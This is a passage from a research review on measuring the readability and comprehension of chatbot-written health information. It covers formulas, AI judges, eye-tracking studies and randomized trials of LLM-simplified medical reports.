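In *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 53 questions in Chinese about a hip disorder in children to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and nearly every character is one syllable, so an English formula can't sensibly count its words or syllables. They scored English versions of the answers instead. Their records don't document a validated translation method.

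A translator's choices can change the grade enormously. The usual Chinese term for hypertension literally means "high blood pressure", and either English term is a correct translation. "She has high blood pressure" has 5 words and 6 syllables, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is

0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 5) − 15.59 = 0.52

"She has hypertension" has 3 words and also 6 syllables:

0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 3) − 15.59 = 9.18

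The Chinese reader sees the same sentence in both cases. The difference would shrink in a long answer, but a translator who prefers clinical terms will make the chatbot's answers look harder to read throughout.

Wang and colleagues told both chatbots to answer in five sentences or fewer, which encourages long sentences and probably also raised the grades. The average Flesch-Kincaid grades were 14.8 for ChatGPT-4o and 15.9 for DeepSeek-R1. After correction for multiple comparisons, the chatbots differed reliably only on Gunning Fog and SMOG.

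Wang and colleagues say the scores are exploratory and not direct evidence of what Chinese caregivers understand. A better option is a formula made for the language in question. Three of the studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed used Spanish formulas for Spanish leaflets, though those formulas also mostly measure the length of words and sentences.

### What no count can see

Even if a study avoided all these problems and scored clean English text with formulas whose results agreed, its grades would not measure most of what makes an answer useful.

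The most obvious gap is that the formulas don't measure whether an answer is correct. In the study of wrist injuries, 8 of the 44 answers had at least one inaccurate or misleading statement. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also had the highest Flesch-Kincaid grades, meaning the hardest text. A patient who chose the chatbot with the lowest grade would have avoided these errors, but only by chance. In Wang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o scored as easier to read than DeepSeek-R1 on two formulas, but surgeons rated its accuracy at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 4.70 for DeepSeek-R1.

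Simplifying a text can introduce errors. When Will and colleagues asked for a fifth-grade version, Gemini turned "mitral valve stenosis", a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, into "A sticky valve". The new phrase is easier to read, but it describes a different problem.

Formulas also don't measure whether an answer is complete. The American Cancer Society's page on papillomas, small growths in the milk ducts, says that they often cause clear or bloody discharge from the nipple and can be painful. Claude's version of the passage calls them small bumps that "are not dangerous and won't hurt you". It doesn't mention the discharge, which is probably why many women would look up the page. Across all the cancer pages, Claude cut the average length from 954 words to 248.

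An answer may also be accurate about something the reader did not ask. Pu and colleagues asked Perplexity whether a mother should stop breastfeeding before her child's anesthesia. It gave a prominent "no", which is about as readable as an answer can get. Perplexity probably answered the question as if it were about weaning, and "no" would be good advice there. But a baby must not feed in the hours before an anesthetic, because milk from the stomach can get into the lungs. The correct fasting times came further down, where a parent might never look.

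Formulas also don't measure whether an answer explains its terms. Krenn and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood test that shows average blood sugar over the past two or three months. A program that counts groups of vowels treats "HbA1c" as one syllable, so it gives "Your HbA1c is high" a grade of −2.2. The plainer "Your long-term blood sugar is high" gets 2.5. If the program counted the five syllables people say in "HbA1c", the first sentence would get 9.6.

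Long terms have the opposite problem. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* points out that an answer about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, can hardly avoid the word "hyperaldosteronism". A good answer would explain the word once and then use it freely, but the formula penalizes every use, even after the reader has learned it. Ten uses in a 300-word answer add about 2.5 grades. The formula gives no credit for the explanation, which may raise the grade further if it makes a sentence longer.

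Finally, the formulas use averages, so they don't account for an answer's length. DeepSeek-V3 had the best readability grades in the dental study, but its answers averaged about 850 words, compared with 280 for GPT-5 Mini. A parent who wants to know whether a black spot is a cavity might well prefer 280 words at grade 11 to 850 words at grade 7.5, especially if the long answer takes a while to get to the point.

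Pu and colleagues found some support for this idea. Gemini's answers were accurate for all 33 questions and scored highest on a checklist of structure and completeness. But anesthesiologists gave Gemini a median of 3 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness, and the other four chatbots a median of 4 each. The researchers suggest that a stressed parent may be better off with a short answer that deals with the immediate worry first, though this is still a guess by doctors about what parents want.

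### What these studies can still show

A formula can reliably detect that one model writes longer words and sentences than another, as long as both answer the same questions and the researchers treat the text the same way. In the dental study, for example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.7 grades below GPT-5 Mini by Flesch-Kincaid and 4.3 below by Coleman-Liau. Formatting probably doesn't explain the gap, since Coleman-Liau is much less sensitive to missing periods. The ranking of the six chatbots was also fairly consistent from question to question. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was between 0.64 and 0.72 for the six formulas.

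Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected researchers' summaries of biomedical papers, usually one sentence long, and had five language models summarize the papers' 35,621 abstracts. They told the models how long each human summary was. The human summaries averaged grade 15.3 by Flesch-Kincaid, slightly below the abstracts at 16.2, while the models' summaries averaged between 18.1 and 23.8. On all seven formulas, every model's summaries scored higher than the human ones. They also scored higher than the abstracts, except that Llama 4 scored slightly lower by Dale-Chall (13.54 against 13.65).

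Part of the difference is sentence length, which averaged 22 words for people and between 25 and 38 for the models. Some of the models' averages are unreliable because the models occasionally repeated themselves at great length, but the gap appears in five models and seven formulas, so it is probably real. It shows that these models, with these instructions, wrote denser summaries than scientists do, but not that scientists found the models' summaries harder to understand.

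The result also doesn't support a general rule about AI writing. Mistral and Qwen wrote shorter sentences than people when Githinji and colleagues asked for plain language, and a model told to write at a particular grade level can usually get close to it. These studies measure a model's style under one set of instructions. A developer could still use such a measurement to notice that a new version has started writing longer sentences.

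A study that applies readability formulas to chatbot answers needs several answers to each question, because a chatbot's wording varies from one attempt to the next. Xiong and colleagues collected only one answer per question from each model, and recommend three to five in future. Reporting words per sentence and syllables per word directly would also help. A developer who learns that the average sentence has grown from 14 words to 22 knows what to fix, and readers are unlikely to mistake that figure for a measure of what a sixth-grader can understand.

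## Reader ratings, eye movements and AI judges as other measures of difficulty

Researchers can measure difficulty more directly than a formula does by asking readers how hard a text is or by recording their eye movements as they read. They can also prompt a language model, known as an AI judge, to rate the text. An AI judge costs almost as little to use as a formula, so it could replace the formulas if its ratings matched what readers experience.

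### Asking people

For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer each one for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, three people rated each explanation, choosing the education level it suited without knowing whom GPT-4 had written it for. The level chosen by the majority became the explanation's rating.

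The raters chose the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third expected from guessing. They thought most of the explanations were at high school level. For 40 of the questions, the researchers had also collected explanations from the web, and the raters chose the intended level for 79 percent of those. Some of that gap probably comes from the sources. The graduate explanations came from journals and research papers, and the elementary ones from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, so they must have been easy to tell apart.

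Flesch Reading Ease scores showed a similar pattern. GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary readers, 45.5 for high school readers and 34.7 for graduates, but scores within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped heavily. Joshi and colleagues suggest using such scores to check whether a model has adapted its writing to its audience. That seems reasonable, because the check only requires noticing when texts meant for different readers have similar scores.

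They also asked adults at each level of education whether an explanation told them something new that connected with what they already knew. People with graduate degrees in physics got a suitable graduate-level explanation from GPT-4 for only 19 percent of the questions. These ratings measure perceived understanding, since someone can feel that an explanation connects with what they know and still misunderstand it.

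The raters in the first study also wrote down their reasons. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) sorted the reasons for 90 of the explanations, 30 at each level. The most common reason was wording, as in "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". But raters also placed explanations at high school or graduate level because of where the topic comes up in the curriculum, and at elementary level because of their examples, which one rater described as "what you'd say to a toddler". A formula can pick up some of the difficult words, but it doesn't measure whether a topic belongs in a college chemistry course or whether an analogy helps.

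### AI judges against formulas

Belem and colleagues then compared more than 20 measures with human labels on five collections of English texts. Their AI judge was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they prompted either to choose one of the three education levels or to give a score from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of texts. It is roughly the share of pairs that a measure puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Leaving out minus signs, which only show whether a high score means hard or easy, they found:

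| Texts | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of syllables | Number of difficult words | AI judge, three levels | AI judge, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Web answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
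| School science lessons | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

They also ranked the measures on each collection and averaged the ranks. The AI judges averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the prompt, while Flesch-Kincaid averaged 11.6. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words rather than a formula, averaged 8.6.

The AI judge's lead was smallest on GPT-4's explanations, the only AI-written texts in the comparison. Ignoring ties, the judge ordered about three-quarters of the pairs the way readers did (a tau of 0.53), and Flesch-Kincaid ordered about two-thirds that way (0.37). Counting syllables did nearly as well as the judge, at 0.47, mostly because GPT-4 wrote more for readers with more education and raters tended to place longer explanations at higher levels. GPT-4's explanations ran to about 85 words for elementary readers and 169 for graduates, estimated by multiplying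 the average number of sentences by their average length. If a developer told GPT-4 to keep every answer to 100 words, the syllable count would probably lose most of its value as a measure of difficulty.

The "human labels" also come from different sources. The summaries of scientific papers are labeled by the three levels of complexity at which an expert writer produced them, and the science lessons by the school grades they were written for. Nobody rated the difficulty of these texts after reading them, so part of the AI judge's success comes from recognizing how people write for a particular level.

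Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in plain-language summaries written for non-experts. Most of the eight formulas they tested, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with people's judgments of readability. The best AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those judgments, which leaves about two-thirds of their variance unexplained.

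The AI judges' advantage is less secure across a wider range of texts. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, tested ten open models on 14 datasets in six languages. With a simple prompt like those used in earlier research, the AI judge beat the best formula on only six datasets, and their average results were almost identical (0.595 for the judge, 0.599 for the formula). This comparison favors the formulas because it uses whichever one did best on each dataset, and someone scoring new texts wouldn't know which to pick.

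Two changes helped the AI judges. The first was to give them the human raters' scale, with a definition of each level. The second was to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 5 and 40 percent to a score of 6, an ordinary judge reports 5, but the weighted average is 5.4. The weighted average can distinguish similar texts that an ordinary judge often scores the same. In a test of picking the simpler of two sentences, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

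Grossman and Chen then combined the judge with a formula, giving the judge more weight when it reported more confidence in its rating. The combination beat the best formula on all 14 datasets. On medical sentences, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the formula. It also did slightly better on average than the improved judge alone, so the formulas still add some information. Few researchers have switched to AI judges, though. Grossman and Chen found 337 papers published in 2025 that applied readability formulas and five that prompted a language model instead.

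In some collections, a simple count matches difficulty levels better than an AI judge does. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) tested newer open models, and its best AI judge correlated at 0.79 with the grades of news articles from Newsela, while average sentence length alone correlated at 0.95. But Newsela's editors rewrite each article for several school grades, largely by shortening sentences, so sentence length partly measures the editors' method. The AI judge did better on British texts for different age groups (0.72 against 0.65) and on Slovene schoolbooks (0.75 against 0.44).

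AI judges are also inconsistent. Thieffry and Martinc ran one model twice on the same 567 texts, using different hardware but the same setting, which normally removes randomness. The two runs disagreed on 11 percent of the ratings, or 23 percent when the prompt included one example text for each level. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, three AI judges agreed with one another less than three human experts did (0.54 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judges scored some texts between 40 and 100 that the experts had scored below 20. These scores also cover fluency and whether the text kept its meaning, so the judges may have missed lost information rather than hard wording.

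### Watching people read

A rating is an opinion that someone forms after reading, while an eye tracker records how their eyes move as they read. Readers' eyes jump along a line, resting on some words and skipping others, and sometimes jump back. When a text is harder to process, their eyes rest longer, skip fewer words and jump back more often.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues used these signs to test how well 20 readability measures predict reading ease. They had 638 adults, 360 native English speakers and 278 non-native speakers, read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* news articles. Experienced language teachers had simplified all 162 paragraphs using their own judgment instead of formulas or fixed guidelines, which avoids much of the problem with Newsela. This shortened the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9. Each person read 27 original paragraphs and simplified versions of 27 others,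 and about 106 people read each version.

Comparing two versions of a paragraph removes most of the effect of its topic. Suppose people spend 260 milliseconds per word on a paragraph about volcanoes and 220 on one about a football transfer. Readers may be slower on volcanoes because they know less about them, even if a readability formula also gives that paragraph a higher grade. If simplified versions take 240 and 215 milliseconds, simplifying saved 20 milliseconds per word on volcanoes and 5 on football. Readers' knowledge of volcanoes affected their speed on both versions, so its effect largely cancels out.

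The researchers therefore calculated two differences for each paragraph:

change in score = score of original − score of simplified version

change in reading = reading measure for original − reading measure for simplified version

They then calculated the correlation between the two across all the paragraphs and across individual sentences. They did this for the time spent on each word, the share of words skipped and the number of backward jumps. In the invented example, a good measure would show a much bigger drop in difficulty for the volcano paragraph than for the football one.

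Nearly all of the 20 readability measures did poorly, and many of their correlations were not statistically significant. The measures included six formulas, two commercial systems used in schools, and six AI judges, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The commercial systems were especially weak, and newer methods did no better overall than formulas from the 1940s. Most measures, especially the formulas, had higher correlations when Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared different texts without controlling for topic. This suggests that some of the formulas' success in older studies came from topics that happen to involve long words.

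Simple properties of the words did better, including their length, how common they are and above all their surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is in its context. It is calculated from the probability that a language model gives the word:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. After "Take one tablet twice a", the word "day" has very low surprisal and "fortnight" has much higher surprisal. The original paragraphs averaged 5.01 bits per word and the simplified ones 4.77, which is like a word's probability rising from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 27.

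The model that supplied these probabilities has only 70 million parameters, very few by current standards. Larger language models usually predict reading times less well, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues tried 31 other models and found that the choice of model mattered much less when they compared two versions of the same text. The main results also held for native and non-native speakers, and for people who knew the question before they read the paragraph.

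Surprisal and word length did better than the formulas on the same data, although the test was arguably very hard for all of them. The teachers' changes were modest and saved native speakers only 12 milliseconds per word, and non-native speakers 32. Correlations shrink when texts differ little, as Klare told the military workshop in 1978, and reading times are noisy even when averaged over 106 people. But there were still differences to predict. In an earlier analysis of 180 of the native speakers, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues, in *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, found that simplifying significantly sped up reading per word in 44 percent of the paragraphs and slowed it down in 21 percent, and a useful measure would help a writer tell these two groups apart.

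The results come from adults reading English news, so they may not apply to children or to people reading about their own illness. The newest AI judge tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and stronger models might do better.

### Why AI judges can match ratings and miss reading ease

An AI judge can agree with people about how hard a text is and still fail to predict how smoothly they read it, partly because of the text's topic. The raters of GPT-4's explanations partly judged whether a subject belonged in high school or graduate school. An AI judge can pick up on this too, which raises its agreement with them. The eye-tracking study deliberately cancels out the effect of topic, which also removes much of what the judge is good at.

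The size of the difference in difficulty also matters, because it is easier to tell a first-grade science lesson from a twelfth-grade one than to estimate how much a teacher's edits have improved a single paragraph. Grossman and Chen used texts from the same language-teaching website as the eye-tracking study. Their simple AI judge correlated at 0.49 with the teachers' levels, the best formula at 0.58 and the two combined at 0.65. Both kinds of measure can therefore often identify the version a teacher meant to be harder, but they are poor at predicting how much harder people will find it to read.

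AI judges also give coarse scores. In their main analysis, Gruteke Klein and colleagues asked the judges for a school grade from 1 to 12. A judge that puts both versions of a paragraph at grade 9 predicts no change. They got similar results with a scale from 1 to 100, but judges may use only a few of its values. Belem and colleagues found that 81 percent of their judge's scores for the science lessons fell on three values.

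People may not be good at judging their own reading either. CARES was trained on people's answers to the question "Which text did you read more quickly?", yet it was one of the weak predictors of reading speed in the eye-tracking study. However, the people who answered that question were comparing texts on different topics.

Thieffry and Martinc accept that their results concern agreement with levels that people assigned, not the effort of reading. Which is more useful depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation suits someone who left school at 16 probably needs something closer to a rating. Someone choosing between two wordings of the same instruction learns more from reading times, because the topic and the reader are already fixed.

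### Reading ease and AI-written text

Reading ease can also be a target when a model generates text. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write short stories and a second to predict how long readers would look at each possible next word. Adding the predicted time to a word's score pushed the story toward words that readers would look at for longer, and subtracting it pushed the story toward words they would read faster. For the same story idea, the faster setting produced a heroine who "had come in second place", and the slower one "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up".

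The researchers then tracked the eyes of 24 people, half of them native speakers. Both groups spent more time on each word in the stories written to be read slowly and less in the stories written to be read quickly. The settings also changed how difficult people rated the texts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and the reading changed with it. The slower settings tended to produce longer, rarer words but shorter sentences, so judging the stories by sentence length alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

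*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI writing by predicted reading time. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 to rewrite 496 news articles in its own words while keeping the same facts, and trained a model on eye-tracking data to estimate how long people would take to read each version.

| Average per article | Human version | GPT-5.6 version | Average change |
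|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The AI versions were shorter but were predicted to take slightly longer to read per word, so readers would save only a second and a half per article. No people read these articles, and the difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is much smaller than the prediction model's typical error of 15 to 16 milliseconds for a single text. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random error, so the difference could still be real. But averaging wouldn't remove a consistent error in the predictions for AI writing, which is possible because the model was trained on data from people reading news, a novel and encyclopedia entries, not AI rewrites.

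Surprisal may understate the difficulty of chatbot answers, although Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend it for texts in general. Teachers who simplified the *Guardian* articles lowered their surprisal by about 5 percent. GPT-5.6 lowered it by 6.5 percent without trying to simplify, while using longer and rarer words. The two studies used different models to calculate surprisal, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, language models tend to choose words that other language models also rate as likely, and a patient may not expect those words. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested surprisal only on text that people had written and simplified, so its good results may not carry over to chatbot answers.

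### Easy to read and still misunderstood

Most people would read "Your nodes are positive" without pausing or looking back, so an eye tracker would record easy reading. Someone who mistakes "positive" for good news has no reason to slow down, because the sentence makes sense to them.

Asking that person for a rating wouldn't help much either. They would probably say the sentence was simple, since people can't report a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. Readers who come across a difficult word like "febrile" at least know that they are missing something. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with people's ratings would miss the same misunderstandings.

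Simplifying a text can make it easier to read without improving comprehension, or improve comprehension while slowing reading. Among the 180 native speakers in the earlier eye-tracking analysis, 42 percent read the simplified paragraphs more fluently, but only 2 percent answered significantly more questions correctly. The 2 percent figure is less certain because each person answered only one question per paragraph. Rets and Rogaten studied 37 adults who spoke English as a second language. Simplified texts improved their comprehension but took them longer to process on the first reading, so slower reading is sometimes a sign that people are understanding more.

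We can't tell from the gaze-guided stories whether the easier ones were understood better. Participants answered 94.4 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, which left almost no room for improvement.

The studies of AI judges by Belem and colleagues, Cachola and colleagues, Grossman and Chen, and Thieffry and Martinc all compare the judges with people's ratings or with levels that writers and editors assigned. None compares a judge's scores with what readers understood, which is the comparison that matters most for a patient. The 638 people in the eye-tracking study answered a multiple-choice question after every paragraph, and six AI judges have already graded both versions of those paragraphs. Without testing new readers, researchers could check whether a bigger drop in a judge's grade goes with more correct answers.

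## Comprehension tests of AI-written text

Few studies have tested whether people understand AI-written text. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies, many of them about language models rewriting scan reports for patients. The models lowered the text's reading level by two to six grades, but only one randomized trial had directly assessed what patients understood.

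Other tests appeared in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, a language model simplified a difficult text, some people read the original and others the simplified version, and everyone answered the same questions. Comparing the two groups' results with the change in readability score shows whether the formula would have predicted those results.

### Google's trial

At Google, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, ran the largest test. They wanted to make text easier without losing information. A model called Gemini 1.5 Flash did the rewriting, following instructions that another Gemini model kept revising. The team had found only a limited correlation between changes in Flesch-Kincaid scores and people's ratings, so they used AI judges instead of the formula. One judge rated the rewrites' readability from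 1 to 10. The other matched each claim in the original to the rewrite and gave penalty points for anything missing, distorted or invented. Each set of instructions then got a score:

score = average readability − (average penalty ÷ 10)

Each invented fact carried a penalty of 4 points, equal to 0.4 points on the readability scale. Instructions that made rewrites one point more readable would therefore have scored higher even if they added two invented facts to every text. The team stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had leveled off, and chose the final instructions by hand.

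They then tested the rewrites on 4,563 adults, using 31 short passages from six subjects. Each person read the passages from one subject, and the researchers screened out anyone who had studied that subject. They randomly assigned people to the original passages, the simplified ones or both, and to an open-book or a closed-book test, which made six groups. Each passage had two questions, each with five possible answers. The researchers had written the questions from the originals without seeing the rewrites.

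In the open-book test, people who read the originals got 44.3 percent of the questions right, and people who read the simplified passages got 48.2 percent. The gain of 3.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3) is less than half a question on a ten-question test. Random guessing would give 20 percent, so if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, the share of questions people could answer without guessing rose from about 30 to 35 percent. Scores were up to nine points lower in the closed-book test, but people who read the simplified passages still scored about four points higher than those who read the originals. In the 1982 Navy experiments, by contrast, simpler words helped mainly weak readers who had to answer from memory.

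The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall average was only 3.9, so readers of the simplified biology and literature passages must have scored about two points lower than readers of the originals, a difference small enough to be chance.

The participants came from a survey platform and had little reason to care about the passages, which probably lowered scores in every group. The researchers shortened the passages after a pilot study in which long texts had turned the open-book test into a search for the right sentence. We therefore can't conclude much about chatbot answers of several hundred words.

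### What the most helpful rewrites changed

Guidroz and colleagues print the three questions with the biggest gains alongside their passages, which all come from biomedical articles. The table gives Flesch-Kincaid grades for those passages, based on hand counts with abbreviations read letter by letter.

| Passage | Words, original and rewrite | Flesch-Kincaid grade, original and rewrite | Gain in correct answers |
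|---|---|---|---|
| A lung disease | 90, 115 | 19, 10 | 38 points |
| Cells of the liver | 93, 137 | 19, 14 | 28 points |
| Semaglutide and alcohol in rodents | 89, 111 | 20, 16 | 28 points |

The lung passage had both the largest fall in grade and the largest gain. But the researchers picked these questions because they improved most, so the questions can't show that the formula predicts gains. They do show that a rewrite can help a great deal and still score far above any recommended level, and all three rewrites would have failed a sixth-grade limit.

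The rewrites were also a quarter to a half longer than the originals because Gemini added explanations. Where the original lung passage mentions "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", the rewrite has "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis". The correct answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops, and readers of the original could be sure of that answer only if they knew what fibrosis was. In the rodent passage, "alcohol-induced locomotor stimulation" became "movement caused by alcohol", and the correct answer was that the researchers measured how much the mice moved around after drinking.

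Gemini explained terms that people didn't know, whereas Mac and colleagues mostly shortened words and sentences. This may be why only Google found a gain. Some of that gain could come from matching words, though. A reader who sees "scarring" in both the rewrite and one of the answers can choose correctly without learning much about the disease.

The lung rewrite also contains a mistake. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite calls it "a lung condition that's becoming more common". Neither of the two questions covers this point, so someone could answer both correctly and still believe the mistake.

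### Five German medical documents

In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) ran a study at the university hospital in Mainz using five German documents that patients receive. They told ChatGPT to rewrite each document for a reading level of 11 to 12 years without losing any clinical information. They then randomly gave each of 576 patients without medical training the original or the rewrite of one document and asked them multiple-choice questions about it.

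The average Flesch Reading Ease score rose from 22.9 to 48.4. That is still college-level text on the usual English scale, and much harder to read than the researchers had asked ChatGPT for. Even so, the average share of correct answers rose from 62.2 to 82.2 percent.

| Document | Correct, original | Correct, simplified | Gain in points | Share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 | 70% |
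| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 | 57% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 | 61% |
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 | 71% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 | 20% |

Readers who start at 75 percent have less room to improve, which the last column takes into account. By that measure, gains were similar for four of the documents but not for the pathology report, whose gain was not statistically significant.

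The Flesch scores don't explain why the pathology report was an exception. Stephan and colleagues' statistical test implies that the five increases had a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points around their average of 25.5, so none of the five scores can have risen by less than about 15 points. The pathology report therefore became much easier according to the formula, but people still got 39 percent of the answers wrong. Stephan and colleagues suggest that its abstract diagnostic categories are hard to put into everyday language.

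Five documents are too few to show whether a bigger rise in the score goes with a bigger gain in understanding, because a correlation across five pairs has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. The gains are also imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of about −1 to 21 points for the pathology report and 18 to 36 for the discharge summary. These intervals are too narrow, because each person answered several questions and those answers are not independent. We can say only that the score and comprehension both rose for all five documents.

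The study was also limited to one document of each type, and the researchers chose each rewrite from ten candidates after checking that nothing was missing. They didn't record participants' education. Twenty-seven percent of participants with originals and 21 percent of those with rewrites didn't complete the comprehension questions. If people mostly gave up because they were struggling, the true gain could be larger than reported.

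### A brain scan report

In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a radiologist's report and asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" This is closer to what patients do at home than writing detailed instructions. They then randomly assigned 803 people online to read either the original report or ChatGPT's version.

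People who read the original scored 5.61 out of 7 on a comprehension quiz, and those who read ChatGPT's version scored 5.78. The difference is 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points. It was significant on the researchers' rank-based test (p = 0.007), but an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in averages runs from about −0.02 to 0.36 points, so the true gain could be zero.

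The researchers point out that their participants were highly educated, and those who read the original already got 80 percent right. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the surgical report in Mainz started at 75 percent and rose almost 18 points. Poor data quality may be another reason. The participants earned 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 82 percent had a bachelor's degree or higher, but oddly, 73 percent scored below "adequate" on a standard health literacy test, so some may have clicked through without reading carefully.

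Alarifi and colleagues report no formula scores, so their trial can't show whether a formula would have predicted the small gain. People who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), and the researchers argue that clearer information can worry people. But the correlation could have other causes. Better evidence comes from the randomized comparison, in which anxiety was practically the same in both groups.

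### Confidence and understanding

Simplified text usually makes people feel that they understand more, and this feeling can increase much more than their understanding does. Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*. ChatGPT summarized 30 reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine. Four patient volunteers read each report and then its summary. After each one, they wrote down what they thought the radiologist's main point was, and the researchers compared their answers with a radiologist's.

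| | After the original report | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Main point matched the radiologist's | 60% | 74% |
| Confident of having understood | 26% | 98% |

The volunteers were confident more often than they were right when they read the summaries, and the reverse was true for the original reports. Almost every response to the summaries expressed confidence and about 27 percent missed the main point, so at least 23 percent must have been both confident and wrong.

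In 6 percent of responses, understanding seemed to get worse after the summary, because the volunteer's answer had fewer details or was further from the radiologist's. The radiologists' comments suggest how this could happen. One summary described a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, as "a smaller artery in your neck". Another described a brain volume at the 6th percentile, lower than in about 94 percent of people, as "a bit below average". Both phrases would improve a readability score, but they make the findings sound less important. The radiologists judged that a summary had underemphasized a significant finding in 18 percent of their ratings.

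The study had only four volunteers, all 55 or older and all members of the hospital's patient advisory council. They always read the summary second, so some of the gain may come from reading about the same case twice. The researchers also compared only average scores. With 30 reports, they could have checked whether larger drops in grade level went with larger gains, although the answer would have been very uncertain with four readers per report.

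Google's much larger trial had similar results. People who read simplified passages rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale and rated the task 0.33 points easier. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature, where accuracy did not improve on average. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is "not a good proxy for comprehension". In Mainz, too, people rated the simplified pathology report significantly more comprehensible than the original, although their test scores improved little.

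Many studies measure only whether people feel they have understood. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled the results of 38 studies in a meta-analysis. Average perceived understanding was 2.16 out of 5 for radiologists' reports and 4.04 for the simplified versions, while the Flesch-Kincaid grade fell by five or six. They call the change in ratings an 87 percent improvement, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. They warn that the studies relied on people's own ratings, which may not reflect actual understanding, and they call for tests with questions. Someone who feels sure of having understood a simplified report is unlikely to notice its errors, which the meta-analysis found in about 7 percent of simplified reports, with clinically significant errors in about 1 percent.

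Ratings and test scores also differ in two trials of simplified brain MRI reports. Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, gave 100 people in a radiology waiting area in Kiel, Germany, either a conventional report or a simplified one, without telling them that AI was involved. People rated the simplified report 4.00 out of 5 for clarity and structure, against 2.17 for the conventional one. That difference is 1.79 standard deviations, about fifteen times the gain in Alarifi and colleagues' comprehension quiz. The two trials used different reports, and the people in Kiel were older and less educated, so they may have had more to gain. But Horr and colleagues didn't test comprehension, so we don't know how much of the higher rating reflects better understanding.

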